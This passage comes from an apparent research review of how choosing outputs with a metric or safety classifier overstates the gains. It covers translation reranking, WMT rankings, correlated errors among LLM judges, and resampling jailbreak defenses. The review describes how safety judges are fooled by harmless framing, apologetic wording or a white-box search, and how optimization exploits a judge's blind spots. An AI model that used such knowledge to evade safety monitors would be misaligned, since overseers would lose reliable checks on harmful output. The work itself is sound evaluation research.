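Each metric's score is highest for the translations selected with it. Selecting with either neural metric also raises the score on the other. For example, selecting with MetricX raises XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points, 42% of the gain from selecting with XCOMET-XXL itself. A researcher who selected with one and checked with the other would have reported a smaller but clear improvement. The chrF scores fell sharply, but researchers might discount this because chrF is a crude measure that penalizes good paraphrases.

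Human raters then judged translations of 400 source passages for each of six language pairs. They marked the errors in every translation, and the type and severity of the errors determined a score from 0 (no errors) to 25. The same rater scored all the translations of a given passage, so differences in strictness between raters do not affect the comparison, but no second rater checked the result.

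In human ratings, decoding with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX for Chinese to English, even though those translations scored significantly better than greedy ones on other neural metrics. The best system overall was an ensemble that ranked the 128 candidates separately by each of a varied set of neural and lexical metrics, then chose the candidate with the best average rank. Raters scored it significantly better than greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs.

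In one Chinese source sentence, a seller tells a customer that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX and MBR with XCOMET-XXL both chose a translation that said the item was out of stock, which the rater penalized heavily as an accuracy error. Both metrics scored this translation above the correct greedy one, so checking either metric's choice with the other would not have caught the error. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it below the greedy translation, and MBR with the metric ensembles avoided it. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that ensembles help because different metrics have different biases.

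Earlier human studies had found that MBR and QE reranking with a single metric beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text could explain the conflict and found no clear effect. They think the more likely reason is that the underlying models have improved. Older systems made many fluency errors, which selecting by a metric is good at removing. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them to the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. Selection still tended to reduce fluency errors in the high-resource languages, but it added accuracy errors in most language pairs.

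This explanation fits the earlier model of selection on a noisy score, in which only a fraction r of the reported gain is real. When all the candidates are good, the real differences between them shrink but the metric's error doesn't, so r falls. Choosing outputs by the same metric can therefore produce real gains with a weak translation model and none with a strong one.

### Correcting the metric that did the choosing

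The "metric interference" study by Pombal and colleagues looks at individual passages as well as averages. For English-to-Chinese translation, the researchers compared MBR guided by COMET with greedy decoding from the same model. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of passages. In roughly a third, the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell, so the distortion is concentrated in a minority of outputs. The same pattern appeared when they compared COMET scores with human ones.

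Their example of the consequences comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which ranks competing systems first by automatic metrics and then by human evaluation. In 2024, a system called Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding, ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The organizers had anticipated that the rankings might change. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, described the human ranking as superior and said it would replace the automatic one.

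Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It trains a regression model to predict COMET scores from four other metrics, using translations that were chosen without COMET. It then replaces the COMET-guided system's actual COMET scores with the predicted ones. A translation that COMET overrates therefore gets roughly the score that COMET usually gives to translations with similar results on the other metrics.

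The improvement was small. The researchers measured how closely each metric's rankings of pairs of systems, and the confidence in those rankings, matched those from human raters. A perfect match scores 1. Over all pairs that included Tower-v2, uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277 and MINTADJUST 0.8278. Among pairs of strong systems, they scored 0.678 and 0.685. One variant reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same test data, so part of its lead may be luck. XCOMET and MetricX did no better than uncorrected COMET, scoring 0.820 and 0.822.

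Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a more basic limit, because the other metrics share some of COMET's biases and selection therefore distorts their scores too. In the shipping example, a correction for MetricX that relied on XCOMET-XXL would not have fixed the mistake.

### The 2025 translation competition

The organizers of WMT 2025 knew that some competitors had optimized the metrics, and they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic scores may favor systems that use reranking. They tried to limit this bias by averaging five metrics for most language pairs: three trained neural metrics and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, using a grading prompt called GEMBA-ESA. They included the language-model judges partly to reduce the advantage of reranking, but some competitors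 had used the same grading method as a reward model.

The final remedy was again to let human ratings replace the automatic ranking, but the automatic ranking still decided which systems people evaluated. The organizers chose the eight best small open systems by automatic score, then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18 per language pair, with the best of the rest. For systems outside this group, the automatic rank remained the official result. Human evaluation could therefore lower the rank of an overrated system but couldn't raise the rank of one that was excluded because the metrics underrated it.

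*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of 16 language pairs. Under human evaluation, it was statistically tied for first place in only two, Korean and Italian. It came second for English to Czech, between eighth and twelfth for Japanese, and between eleventh and sixteenth for Egyptian Arabic. These ranks count the human translation as a competitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the metrics had usually placed lower, was in the top group for 14 pairs under human evaluation.

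Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training explains the difference. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to raise its scores on XCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The competition used a smaller XCOMET model and GEMBA with other judges. This optimization happened during training, whereas a test-time defense selects each output. But the organizers saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or for reranking. The optimization probably brought real benefits, since Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs.

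Averaging scores can fail, as it did for Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. Both language-model judges in the automatic ranking scored GPT-4.1 higher, though one of them was GPT-4.1 itself. But the three trained metrics all favored Shy-hunyuan-MT by enough to put it first. Using five scores gave less protection than it might appear to, because three of them erred in the same direction. Safety judges may also share blind spots, as the next section discusses.

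### Rating harm instead of translation quality

The most pessimistic translation result, that selecting with one metric gave no gain, probably doesn't apply to a large reduction in harmful answers. Gemini's greedy translations left little room for improvement, whereas refusals are much better than the harmful answers a jailbroken model would otherwise give. The detoxification studies support this, since raters confirmed that average toxicity fell. The translation result is more relevant when very few harmful answers are reported for either of two defenses, because the remaining differences in harm are then small and the classifier's errors can determine which defense looks better.

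A few words can make a polite answer dangerous, just as a few words made the fluent translation about stock wrong. An example is a correct quantity in instructions that otherwise read like a warning. A translator can find the error by comparing the translation with the source, but a safety rater has no source text and may need to know whether the instructions would work. Ordinary raters could therefore miss the same answers that the classifier missed.

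Raters also disagree about what counts as harm. Welbl and colleagues' instructions didn't make clear how to treat neutral reporting on war or crime, quotations of toxic text, satire, and rudeness toward hateful groups. Experienced translation raters disagree too. At WMT 2025, the correlation between annotators who scored the same texts ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across language pairs, and was only 0.23 for English to Chinese. Some Serbian translations lost points just for using the Latin alphabet, and their scores ranged from 10 to 90. Repeated ratings can average out random disagreement, but they can't resolve disagreement caused by unclear instructions.

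Human ratings of safety also need larger samples than ratings of translation, because harmful answers are rare. Every translation gets a graded score, so 400 passages provide 400 useful measurements per system. But if 1% of a defense's answers are harmful, a sample of 300 contains only about three harmful ones. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual significance level, takes about 2,300 answers per defense. Reading that much harmful or borderline text is also hard on people. In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of annotators said the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language.

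Welbl and colleagues needed fewer texts for human rating because they oversampled texts with high Perspective scores. This works when most toxic texts have high scores. A defense that resamples until its classifier accepts an answer delivers only answers with low scores from that classifier, so oversampling by that score would do little to help raters find the harmful ones.

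## How independent a second judge is

Because careful human labels are expensive, most evaluations of a defense will have to rely on a second automated judge. That judge will reveal less of the overstatement if it makes errors on the same answers as the guiding classifier.

Since the only harmful answers that a resampling defense delivers are those its guiding classifier missed, the error rate that matters for the second judge is

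P(second judge misses the answer | the answer is harmful and the guiding classifier missed it)

Published false negative rates leave out the last condition. They equal this rate only if the two judges' misses are independent.

Disagreement between two judges doesn't prove that they are independent. Suppose both compute the same harm score, but the second has a laxer cut-off, so the guiding classifier misses 10% of harmful answers and the second judge misses 30%. They disagree on a fifth of all harmful answers, but the second judge misses everything the classifier missed, so it would find none of the harm that the defense left behind.

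### Why judges with different names share errors

Two judges can be built on related models. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, for example, are both based on Meta's Llama models, though from different generations. Judges can also share training data. Eiras and colleagues warn that several of the judges they compared may have trained on their comparison dataset or on very similar examples, because those judges were released after the dataset.

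Shared training labels are a less visible link between judges. If one language model labels the training data for two classifiers, both can learn its mistakes, even if they started from unrelated base models. A shared written policy can also link judges. Llama Guard 3's developers tested it on samples from the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, and MLCommons's own jailbreak evaluator applies a related list.

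Even unrelated judges can make the same mistakes, because some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose 90% of harmful answers are plain and 10% are oblique, with the harmful content implied or buried. Two judges each miss 3% of the plain answers and 70% of the oblique ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each judge then misses 9.7% of harmful answers overall. But 72% of the harmful answers the first judge misses are oblique, so the second judge misses 51% of the answers the first one missed.

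The main difficulty with using a second judge is that even a sound validation study on ordinary answers can understate the judge's false negative rate on the answers that the defense delivers. Such a study would find a rate of 9.7%, but the rate on delivered answers would be five times as high. It would approach 70% if the defense's search also pushed the model toward oblique answers.

### How often language models make the same mistake

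The largest measurements of shared errors come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, averaged across pairs of models, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%.

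Whether two models came from the same company was a poor guide to how much their errors overlapped. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8. On Helm, having the same developer raised it by an average of 2 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An evaluator who chooses the most accurate model available as a second judge may therefore get one whose errors overlap more with those of other strong models.

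These percentages don't carry over directly to safety verdicts. A judge with only two verdicts can be wrong about an answer in only one way, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for safety is how often both judges are wrong about the same answer.

The study's third dataset is closer to this. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. If safety judges' errors were correlated that strongly, the earlier formula implies that a second judge would reveal only about 35% of the overstatement. The 0.65 is probably somewhat too high as a measure of shared model error, because any mistake in a human rating shifts both models' deviations in the same direction.

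Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The resulting error in a model's score is

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

A judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake as the model, and it lowers the model's score on questions that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

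Voting among many judges helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model comes from including weaker models, so the gap doesn't measure correlated errors alone.

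Errors can also become linked through preference leakage, a judge's bias toward models trained on text from a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues found this bias across several models and benchmarks, and describe it as harder to detect than previously known biases. One likely reason is that the trained model and the judge can have different names and developers, so only the record of where the training data came from shows the link. Their experiments concern general quality, but a safety classifier trained on another model's labels could inherit that model's errors in much the same way.

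### Safety judges compared with human labels

Audits of safety judges show which weaknesses are common and which are specific to one judge. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote answers as stories, the false negative rate rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma, and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3's rate fell slightly, from 0.04 to 0.02, although it flagged more harmless answers. If a defense guided by WildGuard drifted toward narrative answers, ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier would tend to miss the same harmful answers, and Llama Guard 3 would be the better check. The evidence is thin because the sample is small. Rewriting the answers as bulleted lists, by contrast, made all four judges slightly more accurate.

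The tests also included deliberate alterations that left the harmful content in place. Under one of these, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on ordinary answers, missed every harmful answer, while the HarmBench classifier missed no more than before. High accuracy on a standard test is therefore a poor guide to which judge will stay accurate on unusual text.

Many language model judges share a bias toward apologetic wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges, from four companies, clearly preferred the apologetic copy, and for GPT-4 Turbo the preference was close to 98%. The other two judges were made by Cohere, where the researchers work. One was almost neutral, and the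 other preferred the copy without the apology.

A more realistic test compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order in which the judge saw the answers could matter more, with shifts of up to 29 points. Judges that agreed more closely with human raters weren't reliably more resistant to such cues. Panels of judges did better than single models, but even the best panel was still sensitive to these cues.

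This shared weakness matters for safety defenses because models often refuse with an apology. Some borderline answers under REINS, the activation-steering defense described earlier, began with a refusal and then gave harmful details. Judges from four companies could all be too lenient on such answers.

The choice between a dedicated classifier and a general chat model also matters. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 answers that three people had each labeled. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three chat models acting as judges had similar precision, between 81% and 94%, but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. The weakest would report almost no harm with or without a defense, so it would be little help in telling a real improvement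 from a false one.

This comparison puts chat models at a disadvantage because all three were small open models, Gao used a single untuned grading prompt, and the dataset was the HarmBench classifier's own validation set. But the chat models were easily misled as well as insensitive. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. Two annotators examined 80 of the reversed cases and disagreed on five, including two where the framing had misled one of them. After resolving the disagreements, they found that all 80 were still harmful.

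### Judges on answers that another judge selected

The best evidence on how judges perform after selection comes from attacks. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people then labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful by the human labels. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

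One of the attacks sampled up to 10,000 answers per request, so StrongREJECT had thousands of chances to produce a false positive. A resampling defense selects for false negatives instead.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset of these answers, half of which were harmful. Most of the judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and changing the cut-off for calling an answer harmful didn't help. On answers from one Llama model, the judge JailJudge rated a random harmful answer as more harmful than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

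The HarmBench classifier appears in all three audits that measured accuracy on individual answers, so its results can be set side by side:

| Answers judged | Share harmful | HarmBench classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own validation set, Gao | About 45% | 90% |
| A standard judge-comparison set, Eiras and colleagues | 50% | 83% |
| The same answers rewritten as stories, Eiras and colleagues | 50% | 75% |
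| Answers to direct requests that StrongREJECT had flagged, Schwinn and colleagues | 50% | 45% for one model's answers, 58% for another's |

Two things besides shared mistakes could explain the last row. The human labelers counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, which may not match the standard the classifier learned. Selection also removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the remaining cases were harder. But this second effect would also occur in a defense, because the guiding classifier removes the obviously harmful answers and leaves the second judge with the difficult ones.

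The audit also measured how much the four judges' errors overlapped. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. Independent errors would have left their accuracy unchanged. Some of this drop may reflect a shared tendency to flag answers rather than a tendency to misread particular answers in the same way. Judges that flagged everything would each be right on half of a balanced set and would all be wrong on the other half. In either case, the judges' agreement was a poor sign that they were right. On several requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

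Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no data on defenses. It also has no human labels for the answers that StrongREJECT passed, which are the ones a defense would deliver. The study shows that selecting answers with one judge can make other judges nearly useless, but the size of this effect for false negatives is still unknown.

### Error rates that did not carry over

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates of its evaluator, which is good practice and still uncommon. The evaluator is an ensemble of language models that checks for refusals, decodes disguised text, and scores separately whether an answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. On 859 human-labeled answers, it passed 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones.

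Those rates can't hold for the benchmark's own results. A judge with a false positive rate of 37.9% would flag at least that share of answers, even if none were harmful. But the evaluator flagged only 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks. Even if none of the jailbreak answers were harmful, the false positive rate on them would be 18.65%, about half the published figure.

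The labeled answers came from only 15 requests, and from a different set of systems than the final benchmark used. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels seemed to vary more with the system that wrote the answer than with the person who labeled it, which suggests that error rates also depend on the system. Nine reviewers agreed well on 40 of the answers, but a single person labeled the rest. The researchers also used this set to choose among candidate evaluators, so the chosen evaluator's measured error rates are probably somewhat too low for answers of that kind.

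No defense was optimized to exploit this evaluator's mistakes. Even so, moving the evaluator to other prompts and systems changed its false positive rate by at least a factor of two, and its false negative rate on the new answers is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise. They also withhold the evaluator's component models and prompts to stop developers from tuning against it. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how closely a defense's classifier is related to the evaluator.

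### Tests of vendor overlap

Two studies found that it made little difference whether a judge and the model it graded came from the same company. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents act in risky situations, such as a request to shut down a computer that is still running important work. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided by majority vote whether each action was safe. The researchers then took 250 actions from each of four models made by those companies, replaced the judge from the model's own company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran the vote again.

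The share of actions rated safe fell by 2.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.4 to 0.8 points for the other three models. All four changes were in the direction self-preference would produce, but every 95% confidence interval included zero. The closest frontier and open-weight models in the study were 12.9 points apart, a gap too large for vendor overlap to explain.

The design limits the size of the effect. With three judges, replacing one changes the verdict only if the other two disagree. If they disagreed on a quarter of the actions, a 2-point change overall would mean an 8-point change on the actions where that judge's vote decided the verdict. The judges also received a written explanation of each scenario's risk, which a judge of ordinary chatbot answers wouldn't have.

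Agreement among judges was also much more informative here than in the audit of attacks. On action safety, a panel of five judges matched the human label in 37 of the 38 cases where it was unanimous, but in only 29 of the 46 where it was split. The most important difference from the attack audit may be that no judge had selected these actions. It was doubtful that voting itself helped. Across 243 audited judgments of all types, the three-judge panel matched the human label 174 times and Gemini alone matched it 180 times. The panel's ten ties, counted here as failures, account for the difference.

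In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) tested 12 image-accepting models on Korean safety prompts, with GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B as judges. Three of the models were from the same family as one of the judges. When the researchers re-scored each of these three using only the unrelated judge, its rank moved by at most two places.

These results are good evidence that using a judge from the same company as one of the models doesn't greatly distort a comparison of models, but they don't carry over to defenses optimized against the judge. A related model writes its answers without access to the judge's verdicts, so any advantage comes from the judge favoring its style on average. A judge that normally misses 5% of harmful answers might miss 7% from a related model. If a defense resamples until that judge accepts, the judge misses every harmful answer that gets through.

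In Gao's tests of the HarmBench classifier, fixed changes to the text reversed 3.4% of its correct "harmful" verdicts. A search that used the classifier's internal weights reversed 21 of 30, although it ran for at most 50 steps and left the harmful text intact. That search was designed to deceive the classifier, whereas a defense can also lower the score by finding a refusal. Still, the comparison shows that a judge's resistance to accidental changes is weak evidence of its resistance to optimization.

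The relation between the guiding classifier and the second judge matters most for a defense, but neither vendor-overlap study tested it because neither included a guiding classifier. The closest evidence comes from the judge-trained version of *ShallowDefend*. The training judge favored that model by only about 2 points, but the model couldn't query the judge while answering.

### Stable rankings and wrong rates

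In *KSAFE-MM*, the average attack success rate on prompts about Korean culture was 30.9% when a flag from either judge counted and 13.8% when both judges had to flag the answer, so they agreed on fewer than half of the answers that at least one of them flagged. Yet the models' rankings under different rules for combining the judges correlated at 0.69 to 0.99 with the ranking in the main results, and the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same.

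A judge can rank models correctly despite large errors because its mistakes often shift every model's score in the same direction. Suppose a judge misses 16.4% of harmful answers and flags 10% of harmless ones. Two systems with harm rates of 2% and 4% would have flag rates of 11.5% and 12.9%. The order is right, but both rates are far too high, and the second system looks only 1.13 times as harmful as the first instead of twice. The MLCommons grading rules divide each system's flag rate by that of a reference system. If the first system were the reference, the second would be graded "Good" instead of the "Fair" its true harm rate would earn.

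Rankings are also less stable for systems that are close together. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, the rankings of six models had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89 across twelve grading prompts for one judge, and 0.74 when the prompts were divided among three judge models. The safest and least safe models kept their places across the single judge's prompts, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 84% of random resamples of the test requests. Most of the sensitivity was in copyright cases, where the flag rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category.

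Two strong defenses are likely to have similar harm rates, because both leave few harmful answers. Ranking them correctly also requires the judge's error rates to be about the same for both, and selecting answers with a classifier related to the judge breaks that condition. In the earlier example with plain and oblique answers, the second judge catches 90% of ordinary harmful answers but only 49% of those that got past the guiding classifier. Suppose one defense resamples with that classifier and leaves a harm rate of 8%, while another uses no classifier and leaves 5%. Ignoring false positives, the second judge would flag 3.9% of answers from the first defense and 4.5% from the second, so the more harmful defense would rank as safer.

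## Ways to separate the optimizer from the evaluator

Optimizing a defense can't exploit a judge's mistakes if neither the defense nor its developers ever consult that judge. *HarmBench* (2024) builds this separation into its benchmark. Developers get a classifier built on Mistral 7B, while a different one, built on Llama 2, produces the final scores, and nobody may optimize directly against it.

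### Judges kept out of development

Building the development classifier on a different base model from the final one should remove some of the errors that come from shared pretraining. This requires a second classifier, which in this case is less accurate, agreeing with human labels 88.6% of the time compared with 93.2% for the final classifier. The paper says the two classifiers are distinct enough for the final score to stay valid. That is less certain for a defense optimized heavily against the development classifier, because that classifier was trained on half of the final classifier's training data and may have learned the same labeling mistakes.

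In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation coupling" for overlap between the judge and the models in a test. Their platform attacks models that accept images and audio as well as text. They chose a judge that was neither the attacker nor any of the six targets, and checked it against WildGuard and human labels. However, each attack lasts up to ten turns and ends as soon as the judge labels a response as full compliance, so the same judge scores the attack and determines when it stops. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. With f = 1% and ten turns, the chance is almost 10%. A defense that stops when its scoring judge approves has the same problem with false negatives, even if the judge is unrelated to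 the model being defended.

Keeping a whole panel of judges out of development takes careful records. Maple and colleagues tried to exclude from their tests any model that was part of their evaluator or had helped create the attacks, but they missed one. Qwen2.5-7B had helped write the prompts for one attack, and the benchmark also tested a compressed copy of it under a slightly different name. They noticed only after running the tests, and kept the results because the overlap could not have changed the model's grade. For the next release, they plan to compare the underlying model files instead of the names companies use when serving them. Developers of a defense would need a similar record of every classifier they consulted, including any that labeled training data. A panel also stops being independent once the developers change the defense in response to its scores.

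### Fresh prompts and separate labels

Testing on new prompts removes overfitting to the old ones but does not correct the classifier's mistakes. The new prompts are also not independent of the evaluator if it was used to choose them. Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks on about 15 development prompts that they did not reuse, but they used their evaluator to help choose the benchmark's 264 requests. They kept requests for which the evaluator had judged at least two of 12 systems' responses unsafe, then favored those with the most responses judged safe. This tends to discard requests on which the evaluator often raises false alarms and to keep some on which it misses harm. It may partly explain why the benchmark's flag rates were so far below the evaluator's measured false positive rate.

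In one test, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares classifiers only on conversations by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting conversations at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

Thresholdout, the Ladder and REUSE allow some reuse of a test set by limiting what developers learn from it. Human labels need the same protection, because a judge's error rates will look too low when measured on labels that developers used to improve it. Wahi tuned the instructions of a judge that rated software until it matched human ratings on 12 of 15 items (80%). On the full set, it matched 28 of 54 (51.9%). If the 15 items were part of the full set, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39 (41%).

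### An ensemble as the guiding classifier

A defense can also average the scores of several classifiers, so that fooling one of them is not enough. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models, both for training a language model and for choosing among its answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. They could still be fooled, because all their members shared some mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the same limit theoretically. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the model aligned with it approaches the best achievable quality. If the members share a bias, the aligned model instead approaches whatever scores best on the biased average.

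Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much averaging can help. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If judges' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.65, roughly the figure found earlier for language models rating résumés, averaging five judges cuts the error variance by 28%, and no number of judges can cut it by more than 35%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that for light-tailed errors, the expected overstatement after choosing the best of K answers is at most √(2v · log K), apart from any constant offset in the scores. For normal errors, v is the variance of the average error. Under this bound, using five judges instead of one only offsets an increase from 10 answers to about 24.

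Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so looking for answers on which the judges disagree won't find every remaining error. The proof is that if all the judges underrate the harm in an answer by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be for a less harmful answer that they had judged correctly. Finding such an error requires an outside standard, such as human labels.

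Mistakes in the outside standard can also look like errors the judges share, because a wrong human label shifts every judge's apparent error in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab propose using two standards whose mistakes are independent, such as labels from two people who work separately on the same answers. Evaluators then measure one judge's errors against the first person's labels and the other judge's errors against the second person's. On average, the labelers' mistakes then add nothing to the covariance between the two judges' measured errors.

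Variety among an ensemble's members matters more than their number. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the best pair combined an external classifier with a linear probe, a classifier that runs on the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's scores than a second external classifier's were. A varied ensemble also produced the translations that human raters liked best. However, ensembles take extra compute, and every member becomes a guiding classifier, so none of them can then be used for independent evaluation.

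### Equal budgets and budget curves

A comparison is unfair if only one of the defenses could query the guiding classifier, even if an independent judge scores the results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimization methods under stated budgets, such as the number of samples per input. For a safety defense, this means giving every rival the same guiding classifier and number of calls, and including plain best-of-n as one of them. The comparison of Test-Time Safety Alignment with SmoothLLM and RESTA lacked this control, which requires some computing but no human labels.

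The budget itself can also be varied. Wahi treats it as a sign of overoptimization when the optimized score keeps improving while an independent assessment gets worse. The earlier resampling example shows what to look for. Suppose that a second judge, whose errors are independent of the guiding classifier's, misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones, refusals included. Its flag rates would be as follows:

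| Query budget | Guiding classifier | Second judge, harm spread evenly over prompts | Second judge, harm concentrated on a fifth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 0% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| 20 | 0% | 7.2% | 18.9% |

At a budget of one, the two judges already differ by 6.7 points, mostly because of the second judge's false positives, so this initial gap is not evidence of exploitation. The gap widens in the last column because the extra queries find more of the guiding classifier's misses, which is evidence of exploitation. Wahi therefore suggests reporting both the size of the gap and its change from the unoptimized baseline.

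This reading of the gap has limits. Scores can drift apart simply because their scales differ, so the judges need a common scale. A mistake that is easy to find may show up in full at the smallest budget, and the gap will then stay constant. The gap will stay narrow if the second judge shares the mistakes that the defense exploits. A widening gap shows that the overstatement is growing, but the defense may still be reducing harm. In the normal model described earlier, expected harm keeps falling as the gap grows. The results should therefore show both curves as well as the difference between them.

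### Correcting a flag rate for the judge's errors

An independent judge's flag rate still isn't a harm rate. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for the expected flag rate can be solved for the harm rate:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses both rates to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

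Suppose a judge flags 3% of a defense's outputs and has a specificity of 99%. If its sensitivity is 70%, the harm rate is 0.02/0.69, or 2.9%. If its sensitivity is 40%, the harm rate is 0.02/0.39, or 5.1%. Small errors in specificity matter just as much when harm is rare. With a sensitivity of 70%, the estimate drops to 1.5% if the specificity is 98%, and to zero if it is 97%.

Researchers have to estimate both rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty that Lee and colleagues include in their variance formula. If the 3% comes from 2,000 outputs, the 70% sensitivity from 100 harmful outputs, and the 99% specificity from 200 harmless ones, the corrected estimate is 2.9% with a 95% margin of about 2.3 points. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. Their rule for dividing the labeling would call for about six harmless outputs per harmful one.

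Once people are labeling outputs, the judge may not be worth using at all. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. The example above also narrowly fails their test. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected estimate would have about 17% more variance than an estimate from the human labels alone.

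The correction can also give impossible answers, which is a useful warning. With the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured for their evaluator, it turns the benchmark's flag rates for plain requests and jailbreaks into harm rates of −59% and −42%. If a defense resamples until its guiding classifier accepts, correcting that classifier's flag rate gives 0/0.

### Why the labels must come from the defended outputs

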